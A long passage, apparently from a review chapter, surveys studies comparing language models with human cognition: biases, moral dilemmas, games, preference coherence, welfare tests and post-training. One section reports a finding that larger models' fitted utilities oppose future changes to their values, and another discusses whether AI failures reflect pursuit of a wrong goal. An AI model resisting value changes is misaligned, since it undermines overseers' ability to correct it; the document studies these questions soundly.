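- You receive $1,000, then choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more.
- You receive $2,000, then choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

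In both cases the sure option leaves you with $1,500, and the gamble leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability. Most people take the sure option in the first case and gamble in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice, rules this out, because only the final amounts should matter. The researchers counted the sure option in both cases as rational. (They put two gambles in the "other" category, although someone who enjoys risk could choose them consistently.)

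On beliefs, the more advanced models were more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro usually gave the rational answer to two of the ten questions, the small but newer Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. On preferences, the more advanced models tended to answer less rationally and more like humans. Claude 2 usually gave the human answer to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Across all the families, newer models gave significantly more human-like answers to these questions than older ones. Larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers than smaller ones, but their increase in human-like answers was not statistically significant.

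Two longer experiments gave similar results. In one, models saw a random series of numbers and forecast the next ones. The smaller models, like people, expected high or low values to last longer than they did. The larger models were nearly right about the next value but made the same error when forecasting five steps ahead. In the other, models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. The larger models' investments depended more on how eye-catching the chart's shape was, which also affects how much people invest.

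Bini and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the trends differ. More data and computing power may help models find the statistically correct answer to a belief question. A preference question has no such answer, and training on human feedback may push the model towards what people like.

Another possible explanation is that larger models remember more of what psychology textbooks say. These books cover both kinds of question, but they usually present the popular answer to a belief question as a mistake and the popular answer to a preference question as what people choose. A model that remembers more of them could show both trends without any change in how it weighs money or evidence. One of the study's results fits this explanation. When the study gave models a summary of the classic findings on people's choices and told them to avoid the mistakes it described, rational answers fell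 by about 29% and human-like answers rose by about 20%.

No one has directly tested either explanation. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions on the same questions would help distinguish them. The size comparison is also flawed because the researchers treated GPT-4o as the small version of GPT-4, even though OpenAI released it more than a year later. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier.

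### The same biases in newer models

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven later models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 business decisions covering six biases. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in a detail that shouldn't matter. For anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate, the detail was such a number. The bias score is

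*s* = *k* × (treatment average − control average) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of points on the answer scale and *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. If an irrelevant high number moves the average answer from 4 to 6 on an 11-point scale, the score is 2/10, or 0.2.

Only anchoring had an effect in the same direction as in humans, and the effect was large. Framing, where the same outcome looks better when described as a gain than as a loss, was reliably reversed. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and the tendency to put more money into a failing project were also reversed in all seven models, but with five decisions per bias, these three reversals could be due to chance. The availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, had no clear effect.

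When a model shows a reversed bias, the human concept predicts the wrong direction of change. The model still isn't rational, because an irrelevant detail changes its answer. The result suggests that the trend towards human-like preferences may not have continued, since framing and loss aversion both concern preferences. However, the two studies used different questions as well as different models, so either could explain the difference in their results.

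Reasoning before answering did not reduce these biases, although it should have if it worked like careful thought in people. But Kraishan could not make the models reason for very long. Claude used an average of 620 tokens (pieces of text) at the highest setting, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero, so the study provides little evidence about longer reasoning. Telling models to restate the numbers in the problem before answering reduced anchoring in all five decisions that tested for it, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance.

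Model size has no uniform effect either. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models on eight biases and found that having more than 32 billion parameters reduced bias in 39.5% of cases.

### Moral dilemmas

Language models can show a human bias more strongly than people do. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing over harm caused by acting. They gave 22 dilemmas to models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. When a dilemma set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more strongly than people.

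A second study, with 490 people, found the same omission bias in models, as well as a bias that people did not share. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whether that meant acting or not acting. The two biases are easy to confuse because answering "no" to "Should I act?" means doing nothing. Asking the question both ways ("Should I act?" and "Should I refrain?") separates them, just as reverse-keyed questionnaire items separate a trait from a habit of agreeing.

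PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that in later dilemmas closer to everyday life, the models still showed both biases, while people showed neither. People's omission bias therefore depended on the kind of dilemma, whereas the models' persisted in both kinds.

Other details of format also affect models' answers. In *CogBias* (2026), three older models picked the first option in 77–79% of answers on one group of tasks. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), the study of relabelled moral dilemmas that Lin cites, concludes that such effects undermine earlier claims about models' moral views.

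Removing a bias also requires deciding what the right answer is. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that a self-driving car that stays on course and hits three people instead of one has not behaved neutrally. They add that a doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate because of what the alternatives are, so a patient who responds to the wording isn't necessarily making a mistake.

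### Games against other players

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same pair plays repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play such games with each other and against simple, human-like strategies. GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, but after a single defection by the other player, it defected in every later round.

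GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different places. A fair solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner who did. Asking it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own changed its behaviour, so it may have been able to recognise the pattern even though it didn't act on it by default.

Models that reason more can move further from people in games. In one classic game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be 50 and the best guess 33. If they have all worked this out, the best guess is 22, and so on towards 0. PsyPost's *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* reports that people guessed 36.7 on average, while the models' averages ranged from 2.8 to 22.2. Against a large group of those people,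 the winning guess would have been about 24, so a model that followed the logic further than they did and guessed 2.8 would have lost to many of them.

PsyPost's *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior* covers experiments in which groups that included reasoning models earned less than groups made up only of cooperative models without reasoning. This could reflect selfishness in the human sense, or the models could be treating the game as a maths problem, since keeping the money maximises a player's own payoff in many such games. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that its goal is to maximise the group's total and checking whether it still keeps the money.

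### Us and them

People tend to speak well of their own group and badly of others. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) tested 56 models for this tendency by having them complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Almost all the base models produced favourable sentences about "us" and unfavourable ones about "them", to about the same degree as people. Only some of the instruction-tuned models did so.

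This result closely matches findings in people, but what it describes depends on the model. A base model has no fixed speaker, so its completions show how people write about their groups, not that the model has a group of its own. In a tuned model, the bias is closer to being a property of the Assistant, and it was less common in those models. Hu and colleagues also found that selecting the training data could reduce the bias.

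### When a few words change the meaning

In all these comparisons, a model may match people only on problems that resemble its training text. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with moral judgements. An earlier study had found a correlation of .95 between people's and GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 acts. Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 of these acts, changing a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter, to alter its meaning. 374 people rated either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

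| Original act and change | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.4 → 1.2 | −3.5 → −3.3 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

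Across all 30 acts, people's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's changed by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. Centaur is a version of Llama that other researchers had trained on about ten million human answers from psychological experiments. Its ratings changed by 1.25 points, only slightly more than Llama's. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's fell from at least .97 on the original acts to between .46 and .64 on the reworded ones.

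The fall in the correlations overstates the problem. People rated every original act as clearly good or clearly bad, so a model that gave +4 to the good ones and −4 to the bad ones would have had a correlation close to 1. The average ratings of the reworded acts were closer together, with many near zero, so a high correlation was harder to reach. People also disagreed more about the reworded acts, so an average near zero often combines opposite opinions. But these differences don't explain why GPT-4o-mini condemned shaving a man almost as strongly as shaming him.

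A second reply is that the models were weak. None of the four was a reasoning model, and Llama and Centaur came closer to people than the other two. Within the study, though, more capable models did not match people more closely. GPT-4o-mini ranked highest of the four on a public chatbot leaderboard, but its ratings changed least. In the riddle experiment, much newer models also followed familiar wording over meaning, at least without extended reasoning. Repeating the moral test with current reasoning models would show whether the objection still holds for moral judgements.

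Schröder and colleagues conclude that psychologists should not use models as participants, and that anyone who uses a model should check it against people's answers each time. The second conclusion follows from their results. The first is broader than a test of 30 acts and four models can support, since a model that fails on these acts could still be accurate on other questions.

### What fades, persists and grows

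The studies cover different models and dates, so the table also gives the comparison behind each entry.

| Effect | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive mistakes on reflection problems | Grew with size, then faded | GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, with almost none in a 2026 test |
| Textbook mistakes about probability | Faded | Older and newer models, up to 2024 |
| In-group bias | Less common after tuning | Base and tuned models, not successive generations |
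| Anchoring | Persists | Seven later models, on five decisions |
| Omission bias | Stronger than in people, trend unknown | Models and people on the same dilemmas |
| Treating altered puzzles as the originals | Persists, though people seldom do it | Nine models, most of them recent, without extended reasoning |
| Human-like choices about money | Grew up to 2024, then unclear | Later models reversed framing on other tasks |
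| Calculating one's own best move in games | Appears to grow with reasoning | News reports of two sets of experiments |

Mistakes faded most clearly on tasks with a known correct answer. Results are less consistent when a task has no such answer or looks like something familiar.

Results can depend as much on the task as on the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually gave the rational answer to the anchoring question that Bini and colleagues used, but later models showed strong anchoring in the business decisions that Kraishan tested. Kraishan found no clear availability effect, but *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports one in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on questions about how common certain words are. Models were more altruistic than people in written dilemmas but less cooperative in some games with payoffs.

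Even a fair mix of tasks can mislead if researchers report only the average. Across both kinds of riddle, the nine models answered 67.9% correctly and people answered 65.8%, but the models did best on the riddles that people found hard and worst on the ones that people found easy.

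## Choice experiments that test whether models have preferences

The experiments in the previous section compared models' choices with people's. Researchers can also ask whether a model's choices are consistent enough to count as preferences. Economists have exact conditions for this that apply to any chooser, human or not.

### What economists require

Economists write *x* ≻ *y* when a chooser prefers *x* to *y*, and *x* ~ *y* when the chooser is indifferent. They usually ask for two things:

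- Completeness: for any two options, the chooser either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if *x* ≻ *y* and *y* ≻ *z*, then *x* ≻ *z*.

If both conditions hold for a list of options, a researcher can assign each option a number, called its utility, so that the preferred option in any pair has the higher number.

Suppose a model picks writing a poem over fixing a program, fixing a program over planning a trip, and planning a trip over writing a poem. Its utilities would have to satisfy

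U(poem) > U(program) > U(trip) > U(poem)

which is impossible, because no number is greater than itself. Each choice looks like a preference, but together they give no answer to the question of which task the model likes best. They also don't help to predict what it would pick if a user offered all three.

A preference should also stay the same when the options are reworded, since it is supposed to be about the options and not their descriptions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) includes a simple version of this requirement, that two labels for the same alternative should have the same probability. If a researcher offers one task as both A and B, a model with no bias towards a label or position should pick each label half the time.

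### Turning choices into scores

People don't choose with perfect consistency, so economists and psychologists use random-utility models, in which each option's utility varies a little from one choice to the next. In the version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of option *x* follows a bell curve with mean μ<sub>x</sub> and variance σ<sub>x</sub>². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

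P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. If the poem has a mean of 1, the program has a mean of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model will choose the poem about 84% of the time. In practice researchers work backwards. They record many choices, find the means and variances that best explain them, and check whether these predict other choices.

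Under such a model, an occasional cycle is noise. Researchers therefore have to decide how closely choices must follow a single order. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards. The weaker one requires the higher-ranked option in every pair to be chosen at least half the time, and the stronger one requires at least 90% of the time. A model that picks the poem in 55% of cases could meet the weaker standard but not the stronger one.

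### Coherence that rises with capability

The best-known study of this kind is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They showed these in pairs to 23 chat models and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to select the most informative ones, then fitted Thurstone's model to the answers.

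Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, made more coherent choices. They were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. (Random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns for three options are cycles.) The value higher-scoring models gave to a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was also closer to the average value of its possible results.

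Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is stronger evidence of preferences than the lack of cycles, because utilities from one kind of question predicted answers to another kind.

A simpler explanation for much of the coherence could be that models report common opinion. Almost everyone thinks that receiving a kayak is better than an asteroid strike, and larger models know more about what people think. A model that repeated such opinions would also produce few cycles. Consistent with this, Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings of more capable models were more alike, which they attribute to shared pre-training data. Models could still have preferences, since people also learn many of theirs from others, but coherence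 alone can't show whether a model has preferences or only knows which outcomes people prefer.

The same method can also rank a character's preferences. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various politicians, the utilities fitted to its answers as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of .98, compared with .13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The fitted utilities therefore describe whichever persona is answering, which by default is the Assistant. All 23 models had been post-trained, so the study can't separate the effect of post-training from that of size.

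Some models chose the same label whenever they weren't confident. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever option was labeled A. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50/50 split, and it also made the utilities better at predicting other choices. The explanation is convincing for this example, but after averaging, a model can look coherent even if the order of the options determines many of its individual answers.

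### How the question changes the answer

Mazeika and colleagues' most striking claim is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated such exchange rates from curves of the form

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives and each country has its own *a* and *b*. Because the curve is logarithmic, a small gap in utility can become a large exchange rate. If two countries share the same *a*, the rate is e raised to the power of the gap in *b* divided by *a*. With *a* = 0.5 (an invented value), a gap of 1.15 gives a rate of about 10 to 1, but a gap of 0.8 gives only about 5 to 1.

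Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the unequal values came from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a "No preference" option, it chose that option for every pair.

This shows that the model's answers don't support a simple statement such as "GPT-4o values Japanese lives more", but it doesn't show that the forced choices were meaningless. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright, as a biased person might. A clearer test would keep the neutral option and offer unequal numbers of lives. A model that values all lives equally should save the larger group, whichever country it is in. If it saved one person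 in Japan over five in the United States, indifference couldn't explain the choice.

Khan and colleagues also gave five models questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, for example by reversing the answer options. This often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In a hiring task, they had the models choose between two versions of a cover letter that expressed opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

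Mazeika and colleagues had found much more stability. They checked this only in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, where the rankings hardly changed across seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels, or after long passages of unrelated code. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study compared. A list that runs from disasters to large gifts will keep roughly the same order even if many neighbouring items swap places, whereas choices between similar cover letters, or between lives in different countries, are all close.

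*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation and includes a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study gave five models the same choices as part of different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47.

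They also had the models compare countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy. For each model they ran 60 tests of whether two tasks produced different answers. The answers differed significantly in 15 tests for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and in 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A more capable model might therefore have fewer cycles within one task but vary its choices more between tasks, though five models from four developers are too few to establish a trend. The greater variation may also arise because a capable model is better at suiting its choices to the text it is writing, just as a ghostwriter would choose different examples for a school essay and a Reddit post without any change in personal taste.

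### One ranking or several

Cycles may also arise because a model draws on several consistent rankings. Suppose it uses each of these three rankings a third of the time:

1. A, B, C
2. B, C, A
3. C, A, B

A beats B in the first and third rankings, B beats C in the first and second, and C beats A in the second and third. Each option beats the next two-thirds of the time, so the overall choices form a cycle even though no single ranking does. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in the eighteenth century.

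Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for this pattern in seven open models. In one set of questions, the models had to decide which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but chose the old woman over the athlete by a wide margin. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted such choices better than one with a single ranking. On these dilemmas, the statistical model with several rankings used the equivalent of about four for GPT-OSS 20B but only one for Google's Gemma 4 31B.

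Their main test is whether a model that usually picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of the other choices. Nearly every model failed this test more often than chance would explain. But a chooser with a single ranking is guaranteed to pass only if the utilities of all options are equally noisy, and Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ between outcomes. If C's utility varies a lot, such a chooser can pick A over C less reliably than A over B. The GPT-OSS cycle is harder to explain this way, because in Thurstone's model the option with the higher mean utility always wins more than half the time, however uneven the noise, which rules out a true cycle.

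The models also broke the rule when they compared the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms. These questions have correct answers and don't involve values, so some of the inconsistency probably comes from how models compare any two things.

### A coin flip outside the conversation

All these experiments ask a model what it prefers, and post-training may have taught it how to answer. Marks and colleagues looked for preferences without asking. They wrote a message in which a user gives an assistant one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. The task is to work out the probability of rolling a total of 7 with two dice if the coin lands heads, or to write a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible if it lands tails. The message stops just before the user announces the result, and the model continues it.

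Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the dice problem had been one of the model's most preferred tasks and the poisoning program one of its least preferred. Marks and colleagues repeated the experiment with every pairing of five preferred and five dispreferred tasks, and ran each pair twice with heads and tails swapped, for 50 versions in total. The model usually gave a much higher probability to the outcome assigned to the preferred task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

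This test improves on asking the model directly in three ways. The model isn't describing itself, so it has less opportunity to give a good-sounding answer. It is also writing the user's words, which post-training doesn't normally teach it to do. And both models had learned from the same text that coins are fair, so the comparison with the base model shows that post-training produced the preference that made the trained model worse at predicting the coin.

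Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles where the preference is located. They suggest that it might belong to the network itself, that the Assistant's traits might have leaked into other characters, or that the model may have learned to write stories that turn out the way the Assistant would like.

"Tails" leads towards a harmful program, so the model may only be steering away from harmful text rather than showing a wider preference about tasks. Post-trained models avoid some harmful text even outside conversations. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, it always changed the subject. Repeating the coin-flip experiment with two harmless tasks, one of which the model usually chooses over the other, would distinguish between these explanations.

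### Whether mistakes look like the pursuit of a wrong goal

If a model has stable preferences that differ from what its developers intended, its failures should point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define incoherence as variance's share of the total error. For programming, they scored each attempt by which automatic checks the code passed. The table shows the calculation for a single check, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

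| How often the model passes | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 60% of attempts | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 90% of attempts | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

For a single check, incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that is nearly always right can therefore have a very high incoherence score, which only means its few failures are unpredictable. A rise in incoherence with capability could partly result from how the score is calculated.

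The results for longer tasks are harder to explain that way. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions, even though the models were less accurate on them. It was also higher in the longer half of attempts at the same question, which were about as accurate as the shorter half, so neither difficulty nor accuracy explains the whole effect. Still, longer reasoning may be a sign that a model is unsure rather than the cause of its inconsistency. When the researchers allowed more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

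As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to move step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks learned the target more quickly than they learned to reach it reliably.

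Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with a known answer, where even a consistent error may have nothing to do with goals. They also say that consistent errors could dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, but they did not test this.

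These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank outcomes consistently when it answers with one letter and still act inconsistently over hundreds of steps. The findings come closer to conflicting on self-preservation. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values. In one of Hägele and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time they asked it an open question about being disconnected. The questions and models differ, but the example shows why a ranking built from one-letter answers may not predict what a model says when it can answer freely.

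### Preference tests in welfare assessments

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's cards now include a section on the model's welfare, which uses preference tests as part of its evidence. The usual reason, given in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), is that many theories hold that a being tends to be better off when its preferences are satisfied. That study compared models' stated preferences with their choices while moving around a virtual environment, and generally found robust correlations between the two.

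According to *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had the model choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 invented tasks. Across all the models tested, the best predictors of a task's popularity were how helpful, harmless and difficult it was. The link with difficulty was strongest in Mythos Preview, which was also the first model to show a significant preference for tasks that allow more independence. In the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Mythos 5 was also somewhat more willing than earlier models to put being more helpful to a user ahead of its own circumstances.

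Choice tests are useful partly because models' statements about themselves can be easy to change. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, that Opus 5 estimated a 41% chance that it deserves moral consideration. Its estimate fell to 15–35% when Anthropic gave it more documents, including a draft of the card. Mythos 5's responses repeatedly included requests for researchers to check its self-reports against evidence from its internal states. But choices can change too. Trhlik and colleagues note that Anthropic reported in one of its own system cards that preferences shifted substantially with who asked and how.

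Post-training would also be expected to produce a preference for helpful and harmless tasks. Mazeika and colleagues easily changed a model's choices by training Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 answers from a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. The new preferences could still be real, since upbringing shapes people's preferences too. But a developer could train a model to make choices that suggest it is content without improving anything for it.

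Preferences measured in one test may also have little influence elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. People often work harder for an outcome they have an interest in, and one might expect the same of models. A lack of extra effort is only weak evidence against an interest, though, because the model may already be doing its best.

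If a model chooses consistently, a ranking can describe its choices, at least in the situations tested. The ranking doesn't show that the model has interests, which would require that what happens could make it better or worse off. A restaurant guide also ranks restaurants without cycles, although nothing is good or bad for the guide. Inconsistent choices don't rule out interests either, since people whose choices change with the wording of a question can still be harmed.

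## Predicting recorded human responses before and after post-training

The experiments described so far mostly measured what models choose. Researchers can also give a model the record of a real experiment and measure the probability it assigns to what each person did next. They can then compare a base model with its post-trained versions to see how post-training affects its ability to predict people.

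### What post-training costs

For their 2026 study of post-training, Binz and colleagues invited other researchers to contribute experimental data. The resulting dataset, Psych-201, holds 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in tasks including gambling, word recognition, economic games and moral dilemmas. They scored models by the average negative log-likelihood described earlier.

The researchers compared models using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation (how much individual scores vary). Instruction-tuned models predicted human responses worse than their base models did, by an average of d = 0.11. The gap was 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models, which also process images. The base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison, at all sizes and in all three families tested (Qwen, Llama and Olmo).

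By convention, even a d of 0.2 is small. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained a Llama model on people's choices from a smaller dataset, Psych-101 (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*). Training lowered the model's average negative log-likelihood from 0.58 to 0.44, an improvement of d = 0.20. The typical probability it gave to a person's actual choice therefore rose from about 56% to 64%. If scores vary about as much in Psych-201, the loss from instruction tuning is roughly half the size of that improvement.

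Post-training made predictions worse in every kind of experiment, but most in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture people's reasoning shortcuts, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Newer models also make fewer human-like reasoning errors, as described earlier, which fits this explanation.

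The main comparison presented every transcript as plain text, without the formatting that marks a conversation. The post-trained models did even worse with that formatting. Post-trained models usually behave like base models on plain text, so their worse predictions can't be due only to the Assistant answering in the participant's place. Post-training also made the network worse at continuing a record of someone else's behaviour.

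Overconfidence explains at most part of the loss, because the post-trained models' most probable answers also matched people's answers less often, as described earlier. To find out how much it explains, researchers could make the post-trained models' probabilities less extreme by whatever amount best fits people's responses, and see how much of the loss remains.

### Worse, or only further behind?

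Qwen's base models became better at predicting people's responses over successive generations, but the gap between them and their instruction-tuned versions widened, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Whether the tuned models themselves got worse depends on how much the base models gained. Call their gain from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5 *g*, in the same standardised units. The tuned models' disadvantage grew by 0.16 − 0.02 = 0.14, so their own change was about

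*g* − 0.14

The tuned models gained about 0.14 less than the base models. If the base models gained 0.20, the tuned models gained about 0.06, but if the base models gained only 0.05, the tuned models lost about 0.09. These figures are approximate because the spread of scores differs between models. For the tuned models not to get worse, the base models had to gain at least 0.02, 0.09 and 0.03 in the three successive steps between generations.

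A decline in how well tuned models predict people is most plausible between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Without a decline, the base models must have gained 0.09 in a single generation, nearly half of what Llama gained on Psych-101 from training on people's own choices. Such a gain is possible, and the generations may also differ in their mix of model sizes, because the largest recent Qwen models have no public base versions. The gaps therefore show that tuned models fell further behind their base models, but not that newer tuned models predict people worse than older ones did.

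### Describing the participant

Researchers often try to make a model's answers more human by describing the person it should imitate, a technique called persona-induction. Binz and colleagues tested it by putting a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results where these were available. The interview made almost no difference to the predictions, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 for a small Llama model to 0.02 for a large one. The result was much the same in studies of development, where age affects how people behave.

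This test may understate how useful a description can be. Halfway through a transcript, a model may have read dozens of choices by the same person, which could reveal more than the person's age or nationality would. A description can help most before the model has seen any responses, so a fairer test would score first responses separately.

Predicting individuals is also difficult in surveys. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used more than 480,000 records from an international survey and found that models simulating individual respondents were right only 30–40% of the time.

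One reason is that many different people fit any short list of traits, as Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*. If a researcher gives a model the same description twice and gets a nurse and then an accountant, the model has not made an error, because both people fit the description.

Kang and colleagues describe a base model as a mixture of possible speakers. In simplified form,

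P(words | conversation) = Σ P(words | speaker, conversation) × P(speaker | conversation)

where the sum runs over every speaker the model could be continuing. A sample of someone's own conversation makes some speakers much more probable than others, so it can identify a person better than a list of traits. In their account, post-training gives the model one consistent voice that hardly depends on the conversation. This resembles the persona selection model, but it concerns what the model loses by settling on one character.

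One study compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of dialogue. The tuned models gave their own replies much higher probabilities than people's replies, while the base models gave both about the same probability. But the base models' replies sometimes went off topic or didn't fit what the speaker wanted. The best results came from having a base model write several possible replies and a tuned model pick one without changing it.

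### Predicting how a group divides

Many researchers want to know how a population will answer rather than what one person will do. *SimBench* tests this with 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, gambles, moral dilemmas and personality questionnaires, from people in more than 130 countries. The score compares the model's total variation distance from the real answers with the distance of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability:

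S = 100 × (1 − model's distance / uniform guess's distance)

In the earlier example, 70% of a group said yes, so a 50/50 guess is 20 percentage points away. Model A predicted 60/40, which is 10 points away, and would score 50. Model B predicted 95/5, which is 25 points away, and would score −25. (The benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, since people sometimes split evenly and the formula would then divide by zero.)

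Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score of the 45 models, 40.8 out of 100. Ten models scored below zero, which means they were less accurate than a uniform guess. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Scores generally rose with model size, by roughly the same amount each time the number of parameters grew by a given factor. This pattern held for both base and instruction-tuned models in the Qwen2.5 family.

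| Parameters | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| 7 billion | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| 14 billion | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| 32 billion | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| 72 billion | 13.3 | 27.6 |

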